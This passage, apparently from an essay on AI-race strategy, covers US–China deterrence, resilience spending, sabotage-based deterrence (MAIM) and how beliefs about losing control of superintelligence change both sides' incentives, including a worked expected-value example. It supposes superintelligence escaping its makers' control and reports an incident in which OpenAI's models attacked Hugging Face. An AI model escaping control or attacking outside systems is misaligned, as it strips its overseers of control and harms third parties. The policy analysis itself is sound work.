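Some defences would start a new contest. China would probably see an American missile shield as a step towards dominance, but would have little reason to fear secure hospital computers or spare electrical transformers. Mueller notes that many resilience measures, though they can be expensive, pose little or no threat to others. This makes them the safest part of the proposal. If both countries adopted them, neither would lose the ability to deter the other.

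### A prize that nobody could control

Governments would also expect to gain less from winning if they thought that superintelligence would escape its makers' control. Katja Grace has pointed out that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, which would then give the leader a reason to stop. Suppose American officials value a controlled system at 100 and a loss of control at −300, and see a 60 per cent chance of losing control if they finish in six months. The expected value of finishing is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 300, or −140, so they would do better to stop even if China offered nothing in return.

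The United States might still continue if it expected China to build the system anyway. But China is twelve months away in the example, so the United States could pause and watch for six months before China caught up. If both governments held the same belief, China would also have a reason to stop once it caught up.

The belief is dangerous if only the follower holds it. If Chinese leaders thought an American system would escape and harm everyone, their estimated loss might rise from 100 to 200. With a protected project, they would lose 50 on average by attacking now and 100 by never attacking. Public warnings about AI could therefore make war more likely if they convinced Beijing but not Washington. Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment suggests that the Pentagon, at least, is not convinced.

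Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Joint research could help governments agree on the danger, especially if each side's scientists repeated the other's tests. An incident such as the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face may persuade officials more than a theoretical argument would, though they could conclude that the company had simply been careless.

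Better evidence could also show that people can control a superintelligent system. That would make the race worth winning again, and the first country to work out how to control such a system might have a reason to keep the method secret. The contest would then move from building superintelligence to controlling it. Sharing safety methods would reduce the risk of disaster, but it could also remove the main reason for both sides to hold back.

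### Routes that conflict

Governments can't combine all these routes. MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, while Mazarr would hide, disperse and protect them. If the United States protected its data centres before China had defences it trusted, China would face the worst column of the earlier table and have reason to attack at once. It would be safer for both countries to strengthen their hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems first, and either postpone protecting their most advanced AI projects or negotiate it.

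Releasing models widely conflicts with keeping dangerous ones from terrorists. Mueller also warns that sharing technology can make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. Identifying who carried out an attack fits with every approach, because it makes it harder for a third country to start a war between two others.

Delaney recommends research on verification both to people who favour MAIM and to people who would rather the United States raced. Without verification, two countries that had stopped under threat of sabotage would each wonder whether the other had continued in secret.
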